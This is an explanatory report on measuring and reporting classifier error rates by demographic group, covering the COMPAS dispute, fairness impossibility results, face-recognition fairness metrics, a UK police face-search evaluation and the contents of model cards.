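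Inferring people's groups from their names, faces or addresses is cheaper than asking them, but it imposes labels on them and can hide real gaps. Suppose a test set has 900 people from a majority with an error rate of 10% and 100 from a minority with an error rate of 20%. A method that guesses group membership correctly 80% of the time will place 260 people in the minority, of whom 180 belong to the majority. The error rate will be about 13% for the inferred minority and 10% for the inferred majority, so the measured gap will be less than 3 points instead of 10. If the guesses and the classifier tend to be wrong about the same people, for instance because their photographs are poor, the measured gap could be too large or too small. A developer who has to infer membership should check the guesses against self-descriptions for a random sample and publish how often the two agree.

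Organisations also leave out results for small groups. The main US national school assessment publishes no average for a group with fewer than 62 pupils, and *Small Area Bayesian Dynamic Borrowing* argues that this obscures the performance of small groups in policy debates. Merging groups can also hide differences between them. *Challenging Data Aggregation Practices* (2025) split Asian physics students into 19 subgroups and found that their estimated average scores before the course ranged from 35.1 to 50.9.

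A developer might withhold figures for a small group because they are unreliable or to protect privacy. A wide interval conveys unreliability better than a blank does, but privacy is a stronger reason. If a table reports one HIV-positive patient over 80 and one missed diagnosis in that group, anyone who knows the patient learns something private. Hiding one cell may not be enough, because readers can subtract the published groups from the total. If a card reports 12 errors in 100 people, and the published groups account for 97 people and 9 errors, readers can work out that all three people in the hidden group were misclassified. The developer should then hide a second cell or round the totals, name the groups it has withheld, and offer the full figures to an auditor under a confidentiality agreement.

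### What a group table needs

A usable table gives each group's positives and negatives separately. In the 10,000-case example, if all ten missed positives were people aged 65 or over and the threshold was 0.3, the table might look like this:

| Group | Threshold | Positives (missed) | False negative rate, 95% interval | Negatives (flagged) | False positive rate, 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
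| 18 to 64 | 0.3 | 72 (0) | 0%, 0% to 5% | 7,200 (338) | 4.7%, 4.2% to 5.2% |
| 65 and over | 0.3 | 20 (10) | 50%, 30% to 70% | 1,980 (119) | 6.0%, 5.0% to 7.1% |
| Women 65 and over (also in the row above) | 0.3 | 11 (7) | 64%, 35% to 85% | 1,050 (66) | 6.3%, 5.0% to 7.9% |
| Age unknown | 0.3 | 8 (0) | 0%, 0% to 32% | 720 (38) | 5.3%, 3.9% to 7.2% |
| Under 18 | Not tested | | | | |

The gap is so large that twenty positives are enough to reveal a problem among older people, but they are too few to show whether the classifier does worse for older women than for older men, among whom it missed 3 of 9 positives. The classifier found all eight positives of unknown age, but that result is also compatible with a true miss rate of 32%.

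Every row should include the threshold because some deployers use different thresholds for different groups. Notes under the table should cover who assigned people to groups, where the data came from, whether the developer chose the groups before seeing the results, and how many other groups it examined. A children's hospital can see from the row for people under 18 that the developer has no evidence about its patients, which it might not notice if the row were missing.

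## What a gap between groups does and does not show

Suppose a model card reports a false positive rate of 30% for one group and 7.5% for another. This gap alone does not show that the model treats the groups unequally, or that someone should change it or stop using it. If the groups are small, the gap may be due to chance. Even if thousands of cases confirm it, the gap can have several causes, and some ways of closing it would make decisions worse for both groups.

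### The COMPAS dispute

The best-known case concerns COMPAS, a tool that scores how likely a criminal defendant is to reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined scores from Broward County, Florida. Among defendants who did not reoffend within two years, COMPAS had rated Black defendants high-risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. Among those who did reoffend, it had rated Black defendants low-risk only about half as often as white defendants. ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased against Black defendants.

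Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating was about equally reliable for both groups. Similar shares of Black and white defendants with that rating went on to reoffend, so its positive predictive value was about the same. Other researchers found that the scores were also well calibrated for both groups.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, reanalysed 6,150 of the defendants and found support for both sides' figures. Her results imply a false positive rate of about 45% for Black defendants and 23% for white defendants at the cut-off ProPublica used. A large gap remained at the higher cut-off that some critics preferred. The odds of a false positive were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants, and still 1.7 times as high after she adjusted for age, sex, criminal record and severity of the charge.

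### Why the rates could not all be equal

The two sides were measuring quantities that a simple identity ties together:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here FPR is the false positive rate, p the prevalence, PPV the positive predictive value and FNR the false negative rate, or miss rate. True positives make up p × (1 − FNR) of all cases, and there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false positives for each true positive. Multiplying these gives false positives as a share of all cases, and dividing the result by 1 − p gives them as a share of actual negatives, which is the FPR.

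The table applies the identity to two groups with the same predictive value (70%) and the same miss rate (30%), but different prevalences.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Truly positive | 500 | 200 |
| Positives found | 350 | 140 |
| False positives | 150 | 60 |
| Truly negative | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 7.5% |

Group A has more true positives, so at the same predictive value it also has more false positives. It also has fewer negatives, so its false positive rate is higher. If the developer cut group A's false positive rate to 7.5% but kept the predictive value at 70%, the group's miss rate would rise from 30% to 82.5%. The developer could not raise group B's false positive rate to 30% at that predictive value, because even a classifier that found every positive in group B would have a false positive rate of only 10.7%. Both groups could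 have a false positive rate of 7.5% and a miss rate of 30%, but then 90% of the flags in group A would be correct, compared with 70% in group B.

Chouldechova showed that whenever prevalence differs between groups, a classifier with the same predictive value for both cannot also have the same false positive and false negative rates. The only useful exception is a classifier that produces no false positives. In the Broward County data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so the equal predictive value that Northpointe defended ruled out the equal error rates that ProPublica wanted. To lower the false positive rate for Black defendants to the rate for white defendants at the same predictive value, COMPAS would have had to miss about 70% of the Black defendants who reoffended.

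Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores, without assuming a threshold. Their three conditions were calibration within each group, the same average score for positives in both groups, and the same average score for negatives in both groups. All three can hold only if the groups have equal prevalence or the model predicts every outcome perfectly.

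The reason is short. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its prevalence. If positives score x on average and negatives score y, then p × x + (1 − p) × y = p, which rearranges to

y = p/(1 − p) × (1 − x)

If positives average 0.7 in both groups, negatives must average 0.3 at a prevalence of 50% and 0.075 at 20%. The negatives' averages can match only if positives average 1 and negatives average 0, which is perfect prediction. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that a model can come close to meeting all three conditions only if prevalences are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. The result also applies to a judge who estimates risks without a computer.

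### One threshold, different risks

Error rates also depend on how risk is distributed within each group. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) explains that accurate risk estimates are expected to produce gaps when these distributions differ. Suppose everyone's true risk is either 20% or 60%, the classifier estimates each person's risk correctly, and the deployer flags anyone whose risk is at least 50%.

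| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People with a 20% risk | 500 | 900 |
| People with a 60% risk | 500 | 100 |
| False positive rate | 33% | 5% |
| False negative rate | 25% | 75% |
| Positive predictive value | 60% | 60% |

The false positive rate is about six times as high in group A, although the classifier estimates everyone's risk correctly. Equal prevalence would not guarantee equal error rates either. If everyone in a third group had a 40% risk, its prevalence would match group A's, but the classifier would flag nobody, giving a false positive rate of 0% and a miss rate of 100%.

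To lower group A's false positive rate to group B's level, the deployer would have to ignore about 420 people with a 60% risk. To raise group B's to group A's level, it would have to flag about 270 people with a 20% risk. Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that such adjustments can harm members of both groups.

This defence of unequal error rates is much weaker for tasks such as face matching than for predictions of uncertain events, such as reoffending or illness. Two photographs either show the same person or they don't, and a tester can use the same mix of matching and non-matching pairs for every group. A gap in such a test is more likely to come from the model, its training data or the images. Corbett-Davies and Goel suggest that a shortage of darker-skinned faces in popular datasets may explain the errors that Gender Shades found.

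### Labels that hide a gap

All these calculations assume that the labels are correct. If the labels are less accurate for one group, a table can show equal error rates even when the model makes more errors on that group.

The standard example is an algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) found that Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. This happened because the algorithm predicted health costs as a proxy for need. Black patients had less access to care, so the health system spent less on them than on equally ill white patients.

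Suppose 200 of the 1,000 people in each of two groups need extra care. Of those 200, 180 have high costs in group A but only 100 do in group B, where more people go without treatment. A model that predicts high costs perfectly would have a miss rate of 0% in both groups when measured against costs, but it would miss 10% of the people who need extra care in group A and 50% in group B.

The COMPAS figures have this weakness too, because records of reoffending don't include people who are never caught. Chouldechova cites FBI figures in which police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes, so some of the apparent false positives may have reoffended. Corbett-Davies and Goel add that police arrest Black and white people at different rates for the same minor offences, such as drug use, so a model that predicts arrests can overstate the risk for minorities. They suggest predicting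 arrests for violent offences instead, where researchers believe this bias is smaller.

A developer cannot detect biased labels from the labels alone. For the healthcare algorithm, the developer could ask doctors to assess the needs of a random sample of patients from each group and compare their assessments with the costs. The card should also describe the label literally, as "costs in the top 10% next year" rather than "high need", so that a hospital knows what the algorithm predicts.

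### Controlled comparisons

Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, deal with how to tell some of these explanations apart. They argue that equal performance is an unreliable sign of fairness even with large and representative datasets. When groups live in different circumstances, the best possible model for each group will usually perform better for some than for others. They recommend adding a controlled comparison to the ordinary table, which works as follows:

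1. Choose a characteristic that might explain the gap, such as age, medical history or the model's own score, using knowledge of how the data arose.
2. Reweight the whole test set so that this characteristic has the same distribution as in the group of interest.
3. Calculate the error rate on the reweighted test set.
4. Subtract it from the group's actual error rate.

A result near zero means that the characteristic accounts for the gap. In the example with risks of 20% and 60%, reweighting all 2,000 people to match group B's mix of scores gives a false positive rate of 5.3%, the same as group B's, so the whole gap comes from the mix of risks. If a difference had remained, the same score would have meant different risks in the two groups.

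Pfohl and colleagues tried this on US census data. When a model predicted who earned more than $50,000, differences in its inputs explained much of the variation in performance between racial and ethnic groups, but they explained less when a model predicted who had public health insurance. For the insurance task, adding race and ethnicity to the inputs improved predictions for nearly every group, which suggests that the original inputs left out something relevant.

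A model can still have serious problems when the result is near zero. If it ignores group membership and fits everyone badly, it can pass because it is equally bad for similar people in every group. The characteristic used for matching may also reflect an injustice. Matching patients on past hospital visits, for example, could hide a gap that exists because one group struggles to get appointments. If people are missing from the data for reasons connected with both their group and their outcome, neither the ordinary table nor the controlled one is reliable without assumptions about who is missing. The card should therefore show both results and state those assumptions.

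### What a deployer might owe each group

Whether a real gap is a reason to change or drop a classifier depends on the standard of fairness the deployer adopts.

The argument for equal error rates is that a defendant who would not reoffend does not deserve a higher chance of punishment than a defendant from another group who would not reoffend either. Chouldechova shows how a gap in error rates leads to unequal sentences. If a high-risk rating adds 12 months to a sentence, false positive rates of 45% for Black defendants and 23% for white defendants mean that, even with equal predictive values, Black defendants who do not reoffend serve on average over two and a half months more than white defendants who do not.

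Supporters of equal calibration reply that a score has to mean the same thing for everyone. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that if a score of 0.6 meant a 60% risk in one group and a 40% risk in another, a judge would have a reason to treat people with the same score differently because of their group. But a discriminatory model can meet this requirement. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a bank that scores loan applicants by neighbourhood alone and ignores their incomes and credit histories. If Black and white applicants from the same neighbourhood default at similar rates, the scores are calibrated. The bank can still use them to refuse creditworthy Black applicants who live in high-risk areas.

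A deployer might instead seek the highest net benefit for each group, however the groups compare. One argument for this is that a developer can always close a gap by making the classifier worse for the group it serves best, which helps nobody. Error rates can also be a poor guide to improvement. In Pfohl and colleagues' simulations, giving a model relevant information about group membership raised its net benefit, but often made it more accurate on positives and less accurate on negatives, or the reverse. But the highest net benefit a developer can achieve depends on how much data it has collected, so a classifier could serve a neglected group badly and still achieve the best result available for that group.

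A minimum standard addresses that problem. A hospital might reject any classifier that misses more than 20% of cases in any group. It would then reject one that misses 40% in every group, despite the equal rates, and accept one that misses 2% in one group and 6% in another. However, the 20% limit needs a justification, and the data for a small group may be too imprecise to show whether the classifier meets it.

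| Standard | Figures the card needs |
|---|---|
| Equal error rates | False positive and false negative rates for each group at the deployer's threshold, with counts |
| Equal calibration | A calibration curve for each group, and the predictive value at the threshold |
| Highest benefit for each group | Net benefit for each group across a range of thresholds, for this model and the alternatives |
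| Minimum standard | Each group's error rates with confidence intervals, including intersectional groups, and the minimum |

Equal error rates seem most important when a flag brings a punishment or an accusation. When a flag brings help, such as extra medical care, combining the highest benefit with a minimum standard makes more sense. A developer who doesn't know how deployers will use the model can support all four standards by publishing each group's calibration curve and its confusion matrix at several thresholds.

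### Separate thresholds for each group

A deployer can close a gap in one error rate by using a different threshold for each group. This generally equalises either the false positive rates or the false negative rates, but not both. Chouldechova thinks letting predictive values differ may be best in some cases, and separate thresholds are one way to do it. In the COMPAS data, allowing even a small difference in predictive value made a wide range of error rates possible.

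The main moral objection to using different thresholds for different groups is that two people with the same risk get different treatment because of their group. If scores are calibrated, a deployer who uses a threshold of 0.5 for one group and 0.2 for another gives less weight to false alarms in the second group. Corbett-Davies and Goel generally favour a single risk threshold for this kind of reason, but they accept exceptions. A lender might use different standards to improve the long-run distribution of wealth, and a university might do so because a diverse student body benefits everyone.

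The objection doesn't apply when separate thresholds correct a miscalibrated score. Women are typically less likely to commit a violent crime than men with similar criminal histories, so a score that ignores gender can overstate women's risk. If men with a score of 0.5 have a 50% risk, but women reach that risk only at 0.65, thresholds of 0.5 for men and 0.65 for women hold both to the same standard. Some US jurisdictions, including Wisconsin, use gender-specific tools for this reason. If a model has separate thresholds, its card should explain whether they correct the scores or equalise error rates.

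US law can complicate either choice. Corbett-Davies and Goel wrote in 2018 that courts give heightened scrutiny to government decisions that explicitly depend on race or gender. In employment and housing, a rule that ignores race can also be illegal if it has an unjustified adverse effect on a protected group. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to use different cut-off scores on employment tests because of race or sex. The Supreme Court's 2023 ruling against race-conscious university admissions has probably made racial thresholds harder to defend elsewhere.

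Setting a separate threshold for each group is also difficult in practice, because the deployer must know which group each person belongs to. A face-recognition system would have to look up or guess a person's race before deciding whether two photographs match. According to *DenseFace* (2026), real systems can rarely use a separate threshold for each racial group.

### Conflicting metrics in face recognition

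Buyers and certifiers of face-recognition systems often want a single fairness figure, but the available metrics can give conflicting results. These systems make a false match when they accept two different people as the same person, and a false non-match when they fail to recognise someone. The international standard ISO/IEC 19795-10 calls for comparing both rates between groups but does not prescribe one overall metric, according to *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (2026). It also recommends using the same threshold for every group. The older practice of picking the most accurate threshold for each group makes systems look fairer than they are, according to *Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2026).

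Much of the disagreement depends on whether a metric uses the difference between the groups' error rates or their ratio. Suppose the false match rate is 1 in 100,000 for one group and 1 in 1,000 for another, while the false non-match rates are 1% and 2%. The false non-match rates differ by one percentage point, about ten times the difference in false match rates. But the second group's false match rate is 100 times the first's, while its false non-match rate is only twice as high.

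The fairness discrepancy rate is a weighted combination of the largest differences between groups in false match and false non-match rates. *Evaluating Proposed Fairness Models for Face Recognition Algorithms* (2022) found that false matches need more than 99% of the weight to contribute properly to the result. A certifier who weighted the two errors equally could therefore overlook a hundredfold gap in false matches. Ratios avoid this problem, but they become huge or impossible to calculate when a group has few or no errors.

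NIST's results from July 2022 show how much the measured gap between groups can vary with the type of error. NIST divided the highest group's error rate by the geometric mean across all groups, so a score of 1 meant parity. Almost all algorithms scored between 1 and 2 for false non-matches, but for false matches they scored from about 6 to over 300, according to Biometric Update's *NIST seeks feedback on measurement of biometric bias*. The vendor Corsight AI announced that its false match rates were equal for Black and white people of both sexes. Its algorithm scored 1.01 for false non-matches and 20.63 for false matches. The announcement and the score of 20.63 can both be correct if another group had the highest false match rate. Singal (2026) reported in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* that disparities persist in NIST's latest tests.

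Metrics can also rank products differently. *Measures of classification bias derived from sample size analysis* (2026) compared five face-recognition classifiers by the difference between their true positive rates for women and men, and by a metric based on the sample size needed to detect that difference, and the two rankings did not match. By the sample-size formula for comparing two groups, detecting a gap of one percentage point takes about 2,300 cases per group when the rates are 98% and 99%, but about 39,000 when they are 50% and 51%.

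The testing company Fime compared 19 fairness metrics under a range of conditions. Its summary, *When fairness metrics disagree operational implications for face recognition systems*, explains that different metrics can lead to different conclusions and that the right one depends on the type of bias. Sanon (2026), in *Certifying fairness in face recognition*, reported a stronger version of the finding, that no single metric can reliably assess demographic bias. Fime sells testing services, so it benefits if buyers think choosing a metric takes expertise, but the arithmetic supports its basic point.

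If a certifier accepts any recognised metric, each vendor can choose the one that makes its product look best. The certifier should therefore name the metric and the largest acceptable gap before testing begins. It should also publish every group's false match and false non-match rates at the common threshold, so that buyers can check whether another metric would have changed the certification decision.

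## A police face-search system: reading a published evaluation

When British police have a picture of an unidentified suspect, such as a CCTV or phone image, they can compare the face with about 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database. Software from Cognitec gives each custody photograph a similarity score and returns the highest-scoring ones above a threshold. A trained operator then compares the faces, and an investigating officer looks for other evidence. Police run around 25,000 of these searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of a test it commissioned from the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute.

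The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) gives the full results, including error rates by ethnicity, gender and age at five thresholds, and standard errors for some of them. Readers cannot tell which threshold applies to real searches, because the police and the Home Office have refused to disclose it.

### The test and its two error rates

The laboratory used photographs of 401 volunteers, who were police cadets or came from agencies for actors and extras. It added one custody-style photograph of each volunteer to a database of about 180,000 real custody photographs, with roughly equal numbers of Asian, Black and white men and women. It then searched the database using the volunteers' other photographs, including selfies. The volunteer's custody-style photograph was in the database for 3,513 searches. For another 3,914, the laboratory left it out, so any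 match was false.

The true positive identification rate (TPIR) is the share of the 3,513 searches that returned the right person. The false positive identification rate (FPIR) is the share of the 3,914 searches that returned anyone above the threshold. These are ordinary true and false positive rates calculated per search, so a search that returns one wrong face counts the same towards FPIR as one that returns fifty.

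| Threshold | TPIR | True matches missed | FPIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 8.1% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 2.6% | 0.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 1.0% | 2.7% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 0.5% | 13.1% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 0.2% | 32.6% |

With no threshold, the right person came top in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches, but every search for someone who was not in the database also returned a list of strangers. The threshold is there to remove the strangers. (The scores measure similarity on Cognitec's own scale, so a score of 0.80 does not mean that the match is 80% likely to be right.)

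The trade-off between missed matches and false positives at each threshold depends on how many of the people police search for are in the database. If one in five are, lowering the threshold from 0.90 to 0.85 finds 11 more people per 1,000 searches and adds about 2 false positives. Lowering it again to 0.80 finds 3 more people and adds 20 false positives, and going further to 0.75 finds 1 more and adds 83. On these photographs, 0.80 is better than 0.85 only if a missed match is more than six times as bad as a false one, and 0.75 is hard to justify.

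The police threshold is probably about 0.80 or lower, but this is an inference from two pieces of evidence. The Home Office wrote that in the test, over 99% of searches at the police's setting found the true match, and TPIR is 99.0% at 0.80 and higher at lower thresholds. The laboratory also used 0.80 to compare false positives between groups, and it wrote that thresholds for such comparisons should be within the range of operational use.

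### Differences between groups

At a threshold of 0.80, the overall FPIR of 2.7% is an average of very different rates for white people (0.04%), Asian people (4.0%) and Black people (5.5%). The rate for Black people is also an average, of 0.4% for men and 9.9% for women.

| Group | TPIR at 0.90 | FPIR at 0.85 | FPIR at 0.80 | FPIR at 0.75 | FPIR at 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 96.9% | 0.0% | 3.0% | 20.9% | 48.0% |
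| Asian men | 99.0% | 0.4% | 5.3% | 15.8% | 38.6% |
| Black women | 90.1% | 1.2% | 9.9% | 38.5% | 71.6% |
| Black men | 83.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 6.2% | 26.8% |
| White women | 92.1% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 3.2% | 14.9% |
| White men | 90.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.6% | 8.4% |

Black women were 15% of the volunteers. If every volunteer appeared in the same number of searches, Black women accounted for more than half of the false positives at the 0.80 threshold, about 58 of 106.

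At a threshold of 0.80, the false match rate for Black men seems only slightly higher than for white men, but at 0.70 it is three times as high. If police use a threshold below 0.80, the comparison at 0.80 understates Black men's greater risk of a false match.

At a threshold of 0.90, no group had any false positives, but the algorithm found only 83.0% of the Black men who were in the database, compared with 99.0% of the Asian men. At 0.80, it found 98.9% of the Black men and 99.6% of the Asian men. Raising the threshold therefore eliminates the gap between groups in false matches but widens the gap in missed matches. A false match can make a suspect of an uninvolved person whose photograph is on file from an old arrest, while a missed match can leave a victim's attacker unidentified.

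Wilding and Boffey reported in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, an investigation for Liberty Investigates and the Guardian, that false positives were almost 100 times as frequent for Black women as for white women at certain settings. The ratio is correct (9.9% against 0.1% at a threshold of 0.80) but very unstable. White volunteers featured in roughly 1,640 searches, and their false positive rate of 0.04% probably means that just one search returned a false match. A second false match would have roughly halved the ratio, and having none would have made it infinite. The ratio also falls to about 5 at a threshold of 0.70, even though the gap between Black and white women widens to 57 percentage points. The difference of about 10 percentage points at 0.80 is a sounder summary.

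### How precise the group figures are

At a threshold of 0.80, the FPIR for Black women was 9.9%, and the laboratory published a standard error of 2.6 points. The 95% interval is therefore 9.9 ± 1.96 × 2.6, or roughly 5% to 15%.

Treating every search as independent would give a much narrower interval. If the 3,914 searches were split equally among the 401 people, about 586 would be for the 60 Black women. The usual formula then gives a standard error of √(0.099 × 0.901 / 586), or about 1.2 points. The published figure is about twice as large because searches for the same volunteer tend to give similar results. The 586 searches therefore give about as much information as 130 independent ones.

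Even the lower end of the interval, 5%, is far above the rate for white people. The difference also remains significant after a correction for multiple comparisons, which the laboratory decided it did not need. It ran 12 main tests, so a Bonferroni correction would require a p-value below about 0.004. The differences in FPIR between ethnic groups and between Black women and Black men meet this threshold, with p-values below 0.001. The overall difference between women and men (p = 0.025) and the difference between age groups (p = 0.005) do not.

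At 0.85, the laboratory said the differences in FPIR were too small to assess as statistically significant, but that is not evidence of equal accuracy. The rates correspond to about seven false positives among Black women and two among everyone else, which is much the same pattern as at 0.80 with far fewer cases. But all seven could have come from one or two women. If the clustering was as strong as at 0.80, the standard error for Black women would be about 1 point, and their true rate could be anywhere from close to zero to about 3%. Showing that the groups have similar rates would require an equivalence test, and 60 women are too few for a strict one.

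Under the laboratory's definition, a system can count as equitable if the variation between groups is not statistically significant. Differences are less likely to be significant in a smaller test, so a system can pass more easily if the tester recruits fewer people.

### The mix of people police search for

The National Physical Laboratory also estimated how the mix of people police search for would affect who is falsely matched. With equal numbers of searches for each of the six groups and a threshold of 0.70, Black women made up 37% of the top-ranked false matches and white men 4%. When the laboratory reweighted the searches to follow arrest figures, Black women's share fell to 9% and white men's rose to 29%. It concluded that the mix of people searched for can affect equitability more than algorithmic bias does.

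The conclusion is correct about who appears on the lists, but the bias is still there. White men make up 69% of the arrests in those figures and Black women 1%, so Black women's share of the false matches is about nine times their share of the searches. Which group looks worse off depends on whether false matches are measured per photograph in the database or per search. Because police would search for many more white men, any one photograph of a white man in the test database was about three times as likely to be the top false match as one of a Black woman. But a search for a Black woman was more than eight times as likely to return a false match as a search for a white man.

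Police decisions also affect how many innocent people from each group appear on the lists. If police arrest and search for members of one group more often, more innocent people from that group will appear, even if the algorithm is equally accurate for everyone.

### Test photographs and real ones

The real database is about 100 times as large as the test database, so each search has far more chances to find a lookalike. If every photograph had the same independent chance of a false match, an FPIR of 0.2% in the test would become about 20% in real use, and 2.7% would become about 94%. This assumption is crude because the real database has many photographs of the same people and a different mix of groups, but false positives must still be more common in real searches of similar quality at the same threshold.

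However, the gap between groups could be narrower. If the 19 million photographs have the same demographic mix as the arrest figures, about 190,000 show Black women, six times as many as in the test, and 13 million show white men, over 400 times as many. Most false matches are with someone from the same group as the person searched for, so the false match rate should rise most for white men.

Image quality is another difference. The volunteers' faces were in focus and fully visible, with about 200 pixels between the eyes, and none of the pictures came from CCTV. The laboratory warned that image quality can change the scores of both true and false matches, and that police might have to adjust the threshold to account for this.

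Scottish figures suggest how different real searches can be. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review retrospective facial search* found that almost 98% of Police Scotland's searches in 2023–24 produced no match or lead. Many of the people searched for may not have been in the database. But Biometric Update's *Poor quality images hold Scottish police facial recognition matches to 2%* reports that the review also found a "sizeable portion" of images from 2019 to 2024 unusable for forensic facial recognition.

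### How the threshold went up and came down

Wilding and Boffey reported that Home Office tests of the algorithm in 2022 had already found more false positives for women than for men and differences between racial groups. The Home Office commissioned the laboratory's test in winter 2023 and received the first findings in March 2024, according to *Police* (Jones, 2026), a written answer to Parliament by the minister Sarah Jones.

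Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024. The National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC) then ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias. The share of searches that returned a potential match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained, and the NPCC reversed the increase the following month. Ministers first heard about the bias that October.

The Home Office published the results on 4 December 2025, more than a year later. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection, had learned of the bias only the week before. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), deputy commissioner Emily Keaney called it "disappointing" that nobody had told the regulator earlier, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and police bodies. Essex Police, by contrast, paused its live face-recognition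 cameras after identifying possible bias, according to the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026).

### Whether the police were right to change it back

The police argue that the higher threshold took away leads they needed. In the NPCC documents that Wilding and Boffey obtained, forces complained that "a once effective tactic" now gave results "of limited benefit". DESIblitz quoted the police lead for the database, who said the decision to revert "was not taken lightly" and was meant to protect the public from people who could cause harm. The police also say human checks protect people from the bias, and they had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches by November 2025.

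Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Metropolitan Police's use of face recognition, questioned whether the technology "only becomes useful if users accept racial and gender biases". He called convenience a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights. The Association of Police and Crime Commissioners (APCC, 2025), which represents the officials who oversee police forces, objected that police had deployed the system without adequate safeguards.

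The police case relies heavily on human checks, which the laboratory did not test. His Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary and Fire & Rescue Services examined them at the government's request and published its findings in November 2026. CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article from a company that sells face-comparison software, summarises the findings. In some cases, officers relied too heavily on possible matches and did not check them enough. Forces did not always record their use of the system, and they kept custody photographs that they should have deleted, so people who should not have been in the database could be falsely matched.

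These findings weaken the argument from human checks. They also make the lack of reported wrongful arrests less reassuring, because a force that has no record of a search may never connect it to a mistaken arrest. A count of wrongful arrests would also leave out people whom police questioned and let go, and nobody knows how many there were.

The inspectors counted 291,341 searches in the year to 31 March 2026, of which 74% returned at least one possible match. The figure from before the threshold rose in 2024 was 56%, but the two percentages may not measure the same thing.

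For every 100 searches, 42 stopped returning a potential match at the higher threshold. The published results don't include the most helpful number, which is how many of those lost leads were true matches. The table shows two invented scenarios that both fit the published percentages.

| Per 100 searches | If most lost leads were false | If most lost leads were true |
|---|---|---|
| People who are in the database | 15 | 50 |
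| Potential matches at the lower threshold | 15 true, 41 false | 50 true, 6 false |
| Potential matches at the higher threshold | 14 true, 0 false | 14 true, 0 false |
| Leads lost | 1 true, 41 false | 36 true, 6 false |

If real photographs score like the volunteers', the middle column should be close to the truth, because the algorithm found 92% of true matches even at 0.90. The NPCC would then have given up a large reduction in false leads to recover very few real ones. If true matches score low when CCTV images are blurred, the right-hand column could be closer, and the complaints from forces would have been justified. The fall from 56% to 14% could have happened in either case, so it was a poor basis for reversing the change.

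Police could test both thresholds by rerunning the original images from past cases in which other evidence later established who the person was. They could count how often the right person appeared and how often only strangers did. In the meantime, they could use the higher threshold by default and allow the lower one for serious crimes, with a written record of each use.

### The replacement algorithm

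The Home Office has bought a new algorithm from Idemia for a national face-matching service. Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan* reports that the algorithm had a TPIR of 100% and an FPIR of 0% for every group across a range of thresholds in the laboratory's test. Cognitec's algorithm did not match those results at any published threshold. However, Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* reports that the police use an old version of Cognitec's software, and that the company says later upgrades have improved accuracy and "significantly minimized bias".

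Idemia's results are much better, but they do not show that the new algorithm will make no errors in use. If the test again included 60 Black women, finding no false match for any of them is compatible with up to 5% of Black women getting a false match from a database of that size, by the rule of three. The results also cannot show how the algorithm will perform with 19 million photographs or with poor images. According to its *Summary* (2025) of the Idemia test, the Home Office plans to base the settings on the laboratory's test and other evidence, and to monitor accuracy and equitability in use.

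It is unclear whether police now use the new algorithm. In December 2025 the Home Office planned to start operational testing early in 2026, but that March an MP was still asking when forces would get it, a question Jones answered in *Police* (2026). In November the inspectors found that the algorithm police used is more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, which suggests that police were still using Cognitec's during at least part of the inspection. The same month, the Home Office announced plans for a law on police face recognition and an independent body with powers to enforce standards (*New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics*, 2026).

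## What published documentation contains and what rules require

Most published documentation gives much less detail about error rates than the National Physical Laboratory's report on police face searches. Researchers have counted how often model cards and regulators' summaries cover broad topics, such as "evaluation" or "bias", but have seldom counted how often they report intervals or thresholds.

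### Model cards on Hugging Face

Most of the counts for model cards come from Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing trained models. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) reports that the site hosted 74,970 models in October 2022. Of these, 32,111 had a card, and they accounted for 90.5% of downloads. A keyword search for the standard sections found that training was the most common, appearing in 74.3% of cards, while 17.4% had a section on limitations and 15.4% had one on evaluation. Cards for the 100 most downloaded models were more complete, but only 47% of them had an evaluation section.

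Liang and colleagues analysed the topics of individual sentences and found performance results in only 26.9% of the evaluation sections, or about 4% of all the model cards. Those results were usually averages over a whole test set. The true share of cards with results was probably higher than 4%, because a keyword search can miss results under an unusual heading.

Later studies found higher rates of reporting, but they measured different things. The *AI Transparency Atlas* examined 100 cards and found evaluation metrics in over 90% of them. This is weak evidence of a sixfold improvement since 2022, because the sample was small and its cards used 52 different names for evaluation sections, so a search for standard headings would have missed some of what the *Atlas* counted. About 60% of the cards covered bias and fairness, often superficially.

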